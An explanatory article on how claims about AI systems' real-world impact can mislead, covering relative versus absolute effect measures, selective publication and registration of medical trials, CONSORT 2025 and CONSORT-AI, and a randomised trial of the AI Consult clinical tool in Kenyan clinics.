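# Reporting standards for claims about the real-world impact of AI

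## What an impact claim says and how it can mislead

A deployment impact claim is a statement that an AI system in actual use changed some outcome by some amount. Hospitals make such claims about errors avoided, employers about hours saved, makers of self-driving cars about crashes prevented, and chatbot developers about harmful replies reduced. Buyers, regulators and the public rely on these figures to judge whether a system is worth having, usually without access to the underlying data. Medicine faced the same problem with drugs decades earlier, so most of the research on how correct numbers can mislead readers comes from medicine.

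An impact claim concerns what happened once people used an AI system, while a benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. Suppose an AI system spots 95% of the dosing mistakes in a test set of old prescriptions. That score doesn't measure whether pharmacists will act on the system's warnings, or how many of the same mistakes they would have caught anyway. An impact claim requires evidence on both points.

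### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim about an invented product might read as follows. Twelve hospital pharmacies filled 20,000 prescriptions from March to August. A computer randomly assigned half to version 3.1 of an AI checker and half to the pharmacies' existing alert software. A wrong dose reached the patient in 1.0% of prescriptions with the AI and 2.0% with the existing software, a difference of 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3).

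The claim includes the system and its version, because developers replace models every few months and a result for version 3.1 may not hold for version 4. It includes the users and the setting, because a checker that helps tired staff on a night shift may add little in a well-staffed pharmacy by day. It also includes the comparator, which is what the group without the AI had instead. Here that was the older alerts, but in other cases it might be usual practice or an earlier model. The same product would probably look better compared with no alerts.

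The outcome also needs to be stated carefully. A wrong dose that reaches a patient is closer to harm than a wrong dose on a screen, but both are proxy outcomes, which researchers measure in place of the result people care about. Another proxy is the number of clinical errors that doctors find in case notes, which researchers counted in Kenyan clinics with an AI tool. The period matters too, because staff may pay unusual attention to a new tool in its first weeks and ignore it months later.

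That leaves the size of the effect and its uncertainty. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) say that every estimate should come with such a measure of uncertainty. Their chapter is part of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. If the invented trial had only 1,000 prescriptions in each group and the same error rates, there would be 10 errors with the AI and 20 without. The estimated reduction would still be one percentage point, but the interval would run from about 21 fewer errors per thousand prescriptions to about one more. A vendor could advertise "half the errors" from a trial of either size.

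Higgins and colleagues also warn against treating related observations as independent. If a study assigns pharmacists rather than prescriptions to the AI, 10,000 prescriptions from twenty pharmacists carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this will usually produce a confidence interval that is too narrow. Makers of AI products can easily make this error, since a log of a million chats may come from a few thousand users.

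### Four measures of one effect

Call the rate of the bad outcome without the AI *b*, the baseline, and the rate with the AI *a*. Then:

- relative reduction = (*b* − *a*) / *b*
- absolute difference = *b* − *a*
- number needed to treat = 1 / (*b* − *a*)
- odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

The risk ratio is *a* / *b*, and the relative reduction is one minus that ratio. The number needed to treat is how many cases staff must handle with the AI to avoid one bad outcome. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

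In an invented example, a pharmacy checker cuts the share of wrong doses from 2% to 1%. A second invented product, which helps insurance clerks complete forms, cuts the share of forms with a mistake from 40% to 20%.

| | Pharmacy | Insurance office |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 40% |
| Rate with the AI | 1% | 20% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute difference | 1 percentage point | 20 percentage points |
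| Bad outcomes avoided per 1,000 cases | 10 | 200 |
| Number needed to treat | 100 | 5 |
| Odds ratio | 0.495 | 0.375 |

An advertiser could say "cuts errors by half" about both an AI tool that prevents one faulty form for every five that clerks process and an AI checker that prevents one wrong dose for every 100 prescriptions. The checker may still be the better buy, since a wrong dose can kill and a faulty form may take only a phone call to fix. But a hospital needs to weigh the cost of 100 checks against the harm of one wrong dose, and it cannot do that from the 50% figure alone.

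Odds ratios can also mislead when readers treat them as risk ratios. The two are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, as in the pharmacy, but they differ when it is common. In the insurance office, the odds of a mistake fall by 62.5%, while the mistakes themselves fall by 50%. A press office that reports the first figure as the fall in mistakes overstates the result. In an example from Cochrane's training slides (2022), 2 of 10 treated people have an event, against 5 of 10 untreated people, which gives a risk ratio of 0.4 and an odds ratio of 0.25.

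A vendor can also choose which event to count. The pharmacy checker raised the share of correct doses from 98% to 99%, which is a relative gain of about 1% in correct doses and a relative fall of 50% in wrong ones. The absolute difference is one percentage point either way, and only its sign changes. According to other Cochrane training slides, risk ratios can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count the good event or the bad one. If a developer reports that a new model makes "half the errors" of the old one, accuracy may have gone from 98% to 99% or from 60% to 80%. "Half" is a fair description for the person who has to correct the errors, but a poor one for a buyer who wants to know how many more tasks will come out right.

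Benefits and harms can also appear on different scales. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, call it "mismatched framing" when reviewers give benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. For example, the maker of a tool for reading X-rays might advertise 40% fewer missed fractures with only a one-percentage-point rise in false alarms. In this example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and doctors miss 3 of them with the tool instead of 5. Among the other 900, false alarms rise from 1% to 2%, or from 9 people to 18. The hospital finds two more fractures and calls back nine more people unnecessarily. That may well be a good exchange, but readers can't tell from the advertisement.

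### Four common faults

The most common fault in impact claims, and the easiest to spot, is giving a relative figure alone. Suppose a chatbot company announces that an update cut harmful replies by 80%. If 5 in 100 replies were harmful before, the update prevents 40,000 harmful replies per million. If the old rate was 5 in a million, it prevents only 4 per million, and the company might have done more good by working on something else.

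A claim may also lack a sound baseline. Suppose a chain of shops puts an AI assistant on its website in January and reports in March that complaints have dropped by 30%, but its complaints drop every year after Christmas. The chain needs to compare its complaints with the counterfactual, the number it would have received in those same months without the assistant. Nobody can observe that number. The number from the months before can stand in for it only if nothing else that affects complaints changed at the same time, which is rarely true.

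The timing of the purchase can cause a subtler error, because managers tend to buy a remedy after a bad spell, which is partly bad luck. Suppose a pharmacy's rate of wrong doses varies by chance between 1% and 2% a month, with an average of 1.5%. If the manager installs a checker after a 2% month, the expected rate for the next month is 1.5% even if the checker does nothing, which would look like a 25% reduction. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

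A comparison group removes much of this problem. Suppose errors fall from 2% to 1% in pharmacies with the checker, and from 2% to 1.4% over the same months in similar pharmacies without it. Comparing before and after would suggest that the AI cut errors by 1 percentage point, but subtracting the 0.6-point fall in the other pharmacies leaves 0.4 points. This estimate assumes that errors would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the AI. Assigning pharmacies to the groups at random gives good grounds for that assumption, much better than if the vendor picks the comparison group afterwards.

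Bias from hand-picked pilot sites is harder to detect, because the pilot itself may be well run. A bank tries an AI assistant in four of its 200 branches, chosen because their managers volunteered, and staff there close loan files 25% faster. In the other branches, with older computers and less willing managers, the gain may be 5% or nothing. This is site selection bias, the error that arises when the places that run a pilot respond differently from the places where the programme is later introduced. Randomly assigning staff within the four branches does not remove it, because even an accurate estimate for those four could be wrong for the rest.

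An impact claim can also mislead when it rests on a single trial that nobody has repeated. Suppose a law firm runs one trial with thirty lawyers over two weeks, finds that AI drafts save a fifth of their time, and quotes that figure for three years, through two changes of model. Even if the model had stayed the same, the result could be due to chance. If forty firms each tested a tool that had no effect, on average one of them would get a 95% confidence interval entirely on the side of time saved, and that firm would have the most reason to publish. The usual remedy is a second trial by other people at another firm.

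### How readers respond to relative figures

Researchers have tested how people respond to a relative figure given alone by changing the wording while keeping the effect the same. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an internet experiment with 2,978 adults, most of them from the United States and Norway. Participants imagined having high cholesterol and being offered statins, daily pills that lower the risk of heart disease, at $50 a month. The pills cut the ten-year risk by 30%, from 6% to 4.2%. Participants were randomly assigned to see this reduction in one of six formats. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats, such as the absolute difference or the number needed to treat.

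Before seeing this, the participants had rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. The relative figure raised uptake whether people cared little or a lot about heart disease, so it was not simply helping them act on their own priorities. But the choice was hypothetical, and 63% of the participants had at least seventeen years of education.

Doctors respond in much the same way. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013) randomly gave 95 hospital doctors in north-east Italy one of three descriptions of the same fictitious drug for high blood pressure. Doctors who read that deaths over five years fell from 7.8% to 6.3% rated its effectiveness at 1.22 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who read of a 20.3% reduction rated it 2.07. A third group read the relative figure together with the 7.8% baseline and rated it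 2.24, so adding the baseline did not lower the rating. If that holds generally (the sample was small), companies need to report both rates, not just the baseline and the relative reduction, so that readers don't have to work out the second rate.

Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, found a similar indifference to the baseline among 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over. Interviewers offered each of them an imaginary drug against heart attacks, with a relative reduction chosen at random from 10% to 60%, and told half of them that the baseline was 10 deaths in 1,000 over three years. About 57% accepted the drug with the baseline and 58% without it. The size of the reduction also mattered surprisingly little. A 10% reduction was accepted by 49%, and the share stayed at about 60% for reductions from 20% to 60%. People apparently took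 the number as a sign that the drug worked and did not weigh it further.

At lectures in Sweden between 2007 and 2009, Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, asked general practitioners to vote by keypad on whether they would take a drug themselves. Sixty-eight percent said yes when told it would cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. When told it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect, 18% said yes. The design is weak because the same audience answered both questions, always with the relative version first, and the wording also switched from risk to chance. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap, which seems reasonable given that the gap is fifty points.

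Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reviews 35 such studies. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute differences by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), a moderate effect, and the reviewers found no difference between health professionals and consumers. People understood the two formats about equally well. But no study in the review measured what people did afterwards, and none included policy makers, who are among the main readers of claims about AI.

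Relative figures can also make harms seem larger than they are. In 1995, a warning was issued in the United Kingdom that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) recount in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* that women were frightened and abortions increased.

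### How often authors leave out the absolute figures

Even leading medical journals have often published abstracts that give a relative figure without the absolute risks behind it. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2006), in *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, examined 222 articles published in 2003 and 2004 in six of the best-known medical journals. Every article reported a ratio in its abstract and used a design that should have made absolute risks available. In 150 of them (68%), the abstract did not give the absolute risks behind the first ratio. About half of those 150 gave them elsewhere in the article, and the other half did not give them at all. For 29 articles, the reviewers could not calculate them from the published data. Absolute risks appeared in the abstracts of 62% of randomised trials, compared with 21% of studies that only followed groups of people over time.

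A later count was little better, although CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks for absolute numbers. Seta, Takahashi and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, examined 334 trial abstracts published in five leading journals in 2016 and found that 169 gave only a ratio, while 8 gave both a ratio and a difference. Giving only relative figures is more common in the news. Marcatto and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which 83% of media reports on medicines gave benefits only in relative terms. A company's press release about an AI product goes through none of the checks that a medical journal applies.

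### The case for relative figures

There is a good reason to report ratios, because a relative reduction often applies better to a new population than an absolute difference does. In a hospital where only 0.2% of prescriptions have a wrong dose, subtracting the one percentage point from the pharmacy result would give an impossible negative error rate. Applying the 50% relative reduction gives a sensible forecast of 0.1%, with a number needed to treat of 1,000.

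Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, used 64,929 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, to test whether absolute differences vary more between studies than ratios do, beyond what chance would produce. The absolute difference varied noticeably more than the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and less in 10% to 15%. The researchers call this supporting evidence, not proof, because the measure of variation is unreliable when studies are few or events are rare. Alonso-Coello and colleagues advise reviewers to apply the relative effect to the baseline risk of each group of patients that a doctor can recognise, which gives a separate absolute difference for each group.

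Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) argue on theoretical grounds in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that only the absolute difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline, both in a whole population and within its subgroups. They also show that, with any measure, applying a result to a new population requires information about that population, and that the information needed depends on the measure.

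AI tools call for particular caution here because they can add errors of their own. Suppose the checker stops half of all wrong doses, but its false alarms lead pharmacists to wrongly change 3 of every thousand correct prescriptions. At a pharmacy with a baseline error rate of 2%, the rate falls to about 1.3%, a relative reduction of 35%. At a pharmacy with a baseline of 0.2%, it doubles to about 0.4%. Either the relative or the absolute reduction from the first pharmacy would mislead a buyer at the second.

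Absolute figures can also make a large effect look small. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers deaths over five years from 4% to 3%, which most doctors would think important but many patients might dismiss as one percentage point. They recommend showing people the absolute effects of other treatments, so that they learn what a large effect looks like, rather than going back to "a 25% reduction", which would also describe a fall from 0.004% to 0.003%. They want journal editors to require the absolute risks beside each ratio and to refuse papers whose authors cannot supply them. For an AI product with a yes-or-no outcome, the equivalent is to report the number of cases with and without the error, both in the group with the AI and in the group without it. From these four counts, a reader can compute all four measures and, if each case is independent, a confidence interval.

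## The reporting rules for medical trials

Medical researchers guard against many of these faults by registering their trials and following a reporting guideline when they write them up. Registering a trial means entering its design and main outcomes in a public database before anyone knows the results. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known guideline, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), to two expert initiatives of 1994, which led to its first version in 1996. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and by 2005 leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 US law required drug companies to report results as well.

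### The trials that doctors never saw

Antidepressants provide some of the best evidence of what happens when outsiders cannot check which trials took place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had records that doctors and journals lacked. A company seeking approval must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on, fix the outcomes and the analysis in advance, and later hand over the raw data for the agency's statisticians to analyze themselves. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

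The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, three were published as negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, and 11 appeared in articles that presented the drug as a success. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 trials presented as successes, the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol. Two of the articles gave that failure less prominence than a better result, and nine left it out.

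Turner and colleagues also compared the size of the benefit, measured as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the missing articles or editors had rejected them.

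Some of the missing trials had been published, but in a form that was hard to use. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, reports that 32 had no article of their own. Nine of these were not published at all, and the other 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Readers could find the trial's own result for the drug against placebo for about one in five of those 23. If an AI company ran twenty pilots and published only an average for the best eight, buyers would be in much the same position, except that there is usually no regulator with a file on all twenty.

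Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all of these accurately. They also reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. Journals overstated the effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. But the newer drugs also had a smaller true effect, 0.24, so the overstatement was still about a fifth. The improvement is encouraging, but it is based on 15 negative trials. The newer drugs' trials were also typically three times as large as the older ones, which may have made them easier to publish regardless of the rules.

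### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial's registry entry states its primary outcome, the result by which researchers agree beforehand to judge the treatment. Without an entry, they can measure a dozen things and put the most flattering first. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, meaning one too large to attribute to chance by the usual test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

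Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the investigators had been free to present those results as their main findings, the share of successful trials might have stayed close to the old 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so they were not a harder test because of more comparisons with effective older drugs. A loss of industry support doesn't fit either, since drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also taken a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

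Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%. Every trial in the later period was registered and none in the earlier one, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when the law that created the registry passed, so those trials cannot have been registered at the outset. Registration partway through can still fix the primary outcome before the final analysis, but it is a weaker safeguard than registration before the first patient enrols. The fall probably overstates what registration alone achieves.

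### CONSORT 2025

CONSORT covers what researchers report once a trial is over. Hopewell and colleagues open their article with a quotation from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The 2025 version replaces the 2010 one. In an online survey, 317 people, including statisticians, doctors, journal editors and patients, voted on possible changes, and 30 experts then discussed the results over two days. The new version has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that shows how many participants entered each group, dropped out and were included in the analysis.

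Seven items are new. Authors now say where others can get the anonymised data and the statistical code, what financial interests they have, and how patients or the public helped with the trial. They also describe how they looked for harms, which participants each analysis includes and what they did about missing data. They give the criteria for choosing sites and the staff who deliver the treatment, and report how staff delivered it in practice. A new open science section groups the data-sharing item with registration, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and funding.

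Several of these would matter a good deal in a trial of an AI tool. Suppose an employer randomly gives an AI assistant to 100 clerks, and 40 stop using it within a week. An analysis of the remaining 60 would probably show a larger gain than an analysis of all 100, because it leaves out those who found the tool useless. Under CONSORT 2025, the researchers would have to state which group they analysed and how much the clerks used the tool.

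Item 26 deals with the problem of relative figures. For each primary and secondary outcome, authors give the number of participants analysed in each group, the number with data available, the result in each group, and the effect size with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, they give the effect in both absolute and relative terms. The 2010 checklist recommended giving both, in a separate item. The 2025 version drops the word "recommended" and lists both measures with the group results.

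The 2010 checklist had a separate item on generalisability, which is how far the findings apply to other people and places. Generalisability is now one of several matters that authors cover under limitations, alongside bias, imprecision and the number of analyses they ran, so an author can deal with it in half a sentence. This seems a pity for anyone who wants to adapt the list to AI products, where results from hand-picked pilot sites are a common weakness. Readers do at least get the locations of the trial and the criteria for choosing sites, and can form their own view.

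### What CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI add

Unlike a drug, software may change during a trial. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out CONSORT-AI, which extends the CONSORT reporting guidelines to trials of AI systems in health care. When they began, in May 2019, they found 316 such trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, of which only 7 had published results. They drafted candidate items, and 103 experts answered a survey about them. Then 31 people met to vote on the items, each of which needed 80% support to pass.

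Fourteen items passed. Two cover the title and abstract, where authors state that the treatment involves AI, what type of model it uses and what it is for. Another covers where the AI fits into the patient's care and who is meant to use it, since the same software might replace a doctor's judgement or add to it. Authors also describe the hardware and connections each site needed, and any adjustment of the model to local data.

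Researchers must name the version of the algorithm, say whether earlier studies tested the same version, and report any changes made during the trial. Four items concern the input, meaning the scans or records the system analyzes. Researchers must explain how they obtained it, what minimum quality they required, how they handled poor or missing data, and what role people had in preparing it, including their training. For example, if a doctor chooses which video clips to submit to a system that finds growths in the bowel, the trial partly tests the doctor's skill.

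One item covers the system's output and another covers how that output was used. If a skin cancer detector gives a probability, the report should say at what percentage the doctor was meant to remove the mole, and whether doctors followed that rule. The report should also describe any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why none was done, and say whether others can access the system or its code. The remaining item covers the ordinary criteria for including patients.

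SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline, covers protocols, which researchers write before a trial starts. Its 15 items largely match those of CONSORT-AI but concern what researchers plan to do, including which version of the system they will use and how they will find and analyse errors. Researchers also summarise the existing evidence for the system. Pre-analysis plans in economics serve a similar purpose.

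### How closely researchers follow the checklists

Three reviews have scored trials of medical AI against CONSORT-AI, with widely differing results. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials published in the two years after the guideline appeared. Half of the trials complied with at least 90% of the items. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that 19 trials in general practice and similar settings adequately reported 65% of the AI items. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 74 reports published up to April 2026, nearly all about large language models. Depending on the item, between 0% and 99% of the reports met it in full.

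| What the report should state | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Zhong and colleagues, 19 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Minimum standard for input data | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| How researchers obtained the input data | 97% | 68% | 12% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| People's part in handling the input | 97% | 79% | 34% |
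| Analysis of the system's errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, and they accepted an abstract that mentioned AI without the type of model. Their 90% also covers 37 general CONSORT items; for the 14 AI items alone, the median was 86%. Ko and colleagues excluded items that did not apply and split each remaining item into questions, all of which a report had to answer. A report that names its model but doesn't state whether the version changed during the trial would fail the version item. The 90% is therefore generous, and the most important gaps are those that appear even under that scoring.

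The algorithm's version is the clearest of these, at 20%. Martindale and colleagues point out that without it, nobody can tell whether two trials of the same product tested the same thing. For chatbots, even the version may not be enough. Ko and colleagues note that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, or for the settings that control how the model generates text. Two trials could use the same version of a model and still test tools that behave quite differently.

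Some items are hard to apply. Certain AI systems for bowel examinations automatically discard images they cannot process, so authors have little to report about poor input. Martindale and colleagues also found it difficult to say what would count as an error by a counselling chatbot, beyond obvious nonsense.

Few authors seem to work from the checklist. Ten of the 65 trials cited CONSORT-AI, and so did 9 of the 74 later reports. Of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. The median trial that cited CONSORT-AI met 96% of the items, compared with 84% for trials that cited no guideline, although careful authors may be more likely both to cite a checklist and to report fully. Trial protocols had similar gaps. Zhong and colleagues checked 21 against SPIRIT-AI and found that 11 named the version of the AI and 5 described plans to analyse errors.

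Medical trials in general are reported less completely than the review of 65 AI trials might suggest. *Evaluating the Reporting Quality of 21,041 Randomized Controlled Trial Articles* used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, to check open-access reports from 1966 to 2024 against CONSORT. Compliance rose from 27.3% in reports published up to 1990 to 56.1% in those from 2010 to 2024. Over the whole period, 15% of reports described how researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments, a precaution that stops staff from steering healthier patients towards the new treatment. Only 2% gave the location of the trial protocol.

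Human experts agreed with 92% of the model's judgements in a sample of 50 papers. The model was nearly always right when it marked an item as present (a precision of 0.96), but it missed about a quarter of the items that were present, judging by its overall score of 0.85, which combines precision with the share of present items found. True compliance is therefore probably higher than 56%.

Reporting of absolute effects is especially poor. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023) used a program to search the text of 385,867 abstracts. Among those from 2015 to 2021 that gave a measure of effect for a yes-or-no outcome, 2.7% gave both an absolute and a relative one. The share was 1.7% in 2005 to 2009 and 1.3% in 2010 to 2014, so the 2010 recommendation to report both had no visible early effect. Under 5% gave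 a number needed to treat. One abstract gave an odds ratio of 9.3 when 95% of one group and 68% of the other had the outcome. The risk ratio was 1.4 and the difference was 27 percentage points.

The program searched for named measures such as the risk difference, so an abstract that gave only the percentage in each group would not count as reporting an absolute effect. Schwartz and colleagues accepted such percentages and found them in most of the trial abstracts they examined. Readers can therefore work out the absolute effect more often than 2.7% suggests, but authors seldom state it. Stang and Rothman note that CONSORT does not specify whether both measures belong in the abstract or only in the full article.

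### Whether checklists improve trials or only their write-ups

The main evidence for CONSORT concerns how completely authors report their trials. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that authors reported 25 of 27 items more completely in journals that endorse the checklist than in journals that do not. The endorsing journals may just be better journals with stricter editors, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the checklist caused the difference.

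A well-reported trial can still be poorly designed or run. CONSORT contains no recommendations on how to design, run or analyse a trial, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade quality. A company could test an AI tool on thirty volunteers for two weeks, let them all know which group they were in, and satisfy every item by reporting this faithfully. Similarly, researchers who never looked for errors can meet the AI extension's item on errors by explaining why they didn't look. The reviews of AI trials provide little evidence about the quality of the trials themselves. Martindale and colleagues deliberately did not assess bias because they were studying reporting.

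The reporting rules probably have some indirect benefit. Researchers who know they must report how they handled missing data may plan for it, and SPIRIT-AI prompts them to consider such questions while they can still change the design. Full reporting also exposes bad trials, which helps readers discount them even if it does nothing for the patients who took part.

Registration gives outsiders a record to compare with the article, whereas a checklist alone relies on authors' descriptions of their own work. Turner and colleagues found 11 articles that presented failed antidepressant trials as successes, which they could detect because the FDA held the original protocols. Those articles could have named an outcome, given both groups' results and added a confidence interval, and readers still couldn't have known that the outcome differed from the one in the protocol. For claims about AI systems,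 a public entry made before the trial, with the primary outcome and the version of the system, would therefore probably achieve more than a longer reporting checklist, but only if someone later compared the entry with the article.

### The drug industry's own advertising code

Drug advertisements in Britain face a stricter rule on relative figures than medical journal abstracts do. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), a division of the drug companies' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), administers the ABPI's code of practice. Under its guidance to the 2021 edition, companies must never cite relative risk without absolute risk, though they may cite absolute risk alone.

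The current edition of the ABPI Code dates from 2024. According to the PMCPA's *Clause 6 Information, Claims, Comparisons and Disparagement*, claims must be balanced and reflect an up-to-date evaluation of all the evidence, so a company cannot cite only its one favourable trial. Companies must also be able to substantiate any claim when asked. If a claim uses clinical trial data, they must ensure, where necessary, that the trial is registered and its results disclosed, which reinforces the registration rules.

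A panel rules on complaints, an appeal board hears appeals, and the PMCPA publishes the cases. Some complaints come from rival companies, which have the expertise to spot a misleading figure and a reason to report it. A complaint by Pfizer against Sanofi ended in December 2025 with findings of breach, including of the clause on accurate and balanced claims. One by Roche against AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo ended the same way in February 2026.

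PAAB, the Canadian board that reviews drug advertising, has a similar rule. A company that gives a relative reduction must also give the absolute reduction, the number needed to treat or the rates in each group. It may not use larger type or a graph to give the relative figure undue emphasis. Both codes apply to medicines, so a firm that sells dose-checking software to a hospital can advertise "half the errors" without breaking either.

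## Randomised trials of AI tools in clinics

Researchers can follow every reporting rule for trials and still leave readers unsure whether an AI tool helped patients, because much depends on which outcome they measured. For example, researchers ran two studies in 2025 of AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' work at a chain of Kenyan clinics. The two studies covered largely the same clinics but measured different outcomes.

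### The first study of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training rather than a doctor. AI Consult works inside the electronic record that the officer fills in during a visit. Whenever the officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer may open, or red for a warning. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

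Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool between January and April 2025. Penda had given it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the data and write the paper.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit on a five-point scale, and the two lowest scores counted as an error. The abstract leads with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper also gives the number needed to treat, which is 18.1 for diagnosis. The absolute reduction in diagnostic errors is therefore 1 divided by 18.1, or 5.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the 16%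 relative reduction gives a baseline error rate of about 35%.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat | Absolute difference | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 8.8 points | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 3.6 points | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 5.5 points | 35% | 29% |
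| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 7.2 points | 57% | 49% |

The tool reduced diagnostic errors by a larger percentage than treatment errors, but it prevented more treatment errors in absolute terms. As the last column shows, the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

The 16% and 13% figures come from March and April only. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, with an interval from an 11.1% fall to a 3.0% rise. Penda then appointed keen users to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool, and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran but displayed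 nothing. The 13% is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A clinic that bought only the software might get a result closer to February's.

Korom and colleagues also project that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. They apply the absolute differences to all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. But 36% of the visits that Penda recorded during the study were of kinds that the researchers left out, such as over-the-counter medicine purchases, for which clinicians usually write no notes. The tool can do little in those visits. Excluding them lowers the projections to about 14,000 and 18,000.

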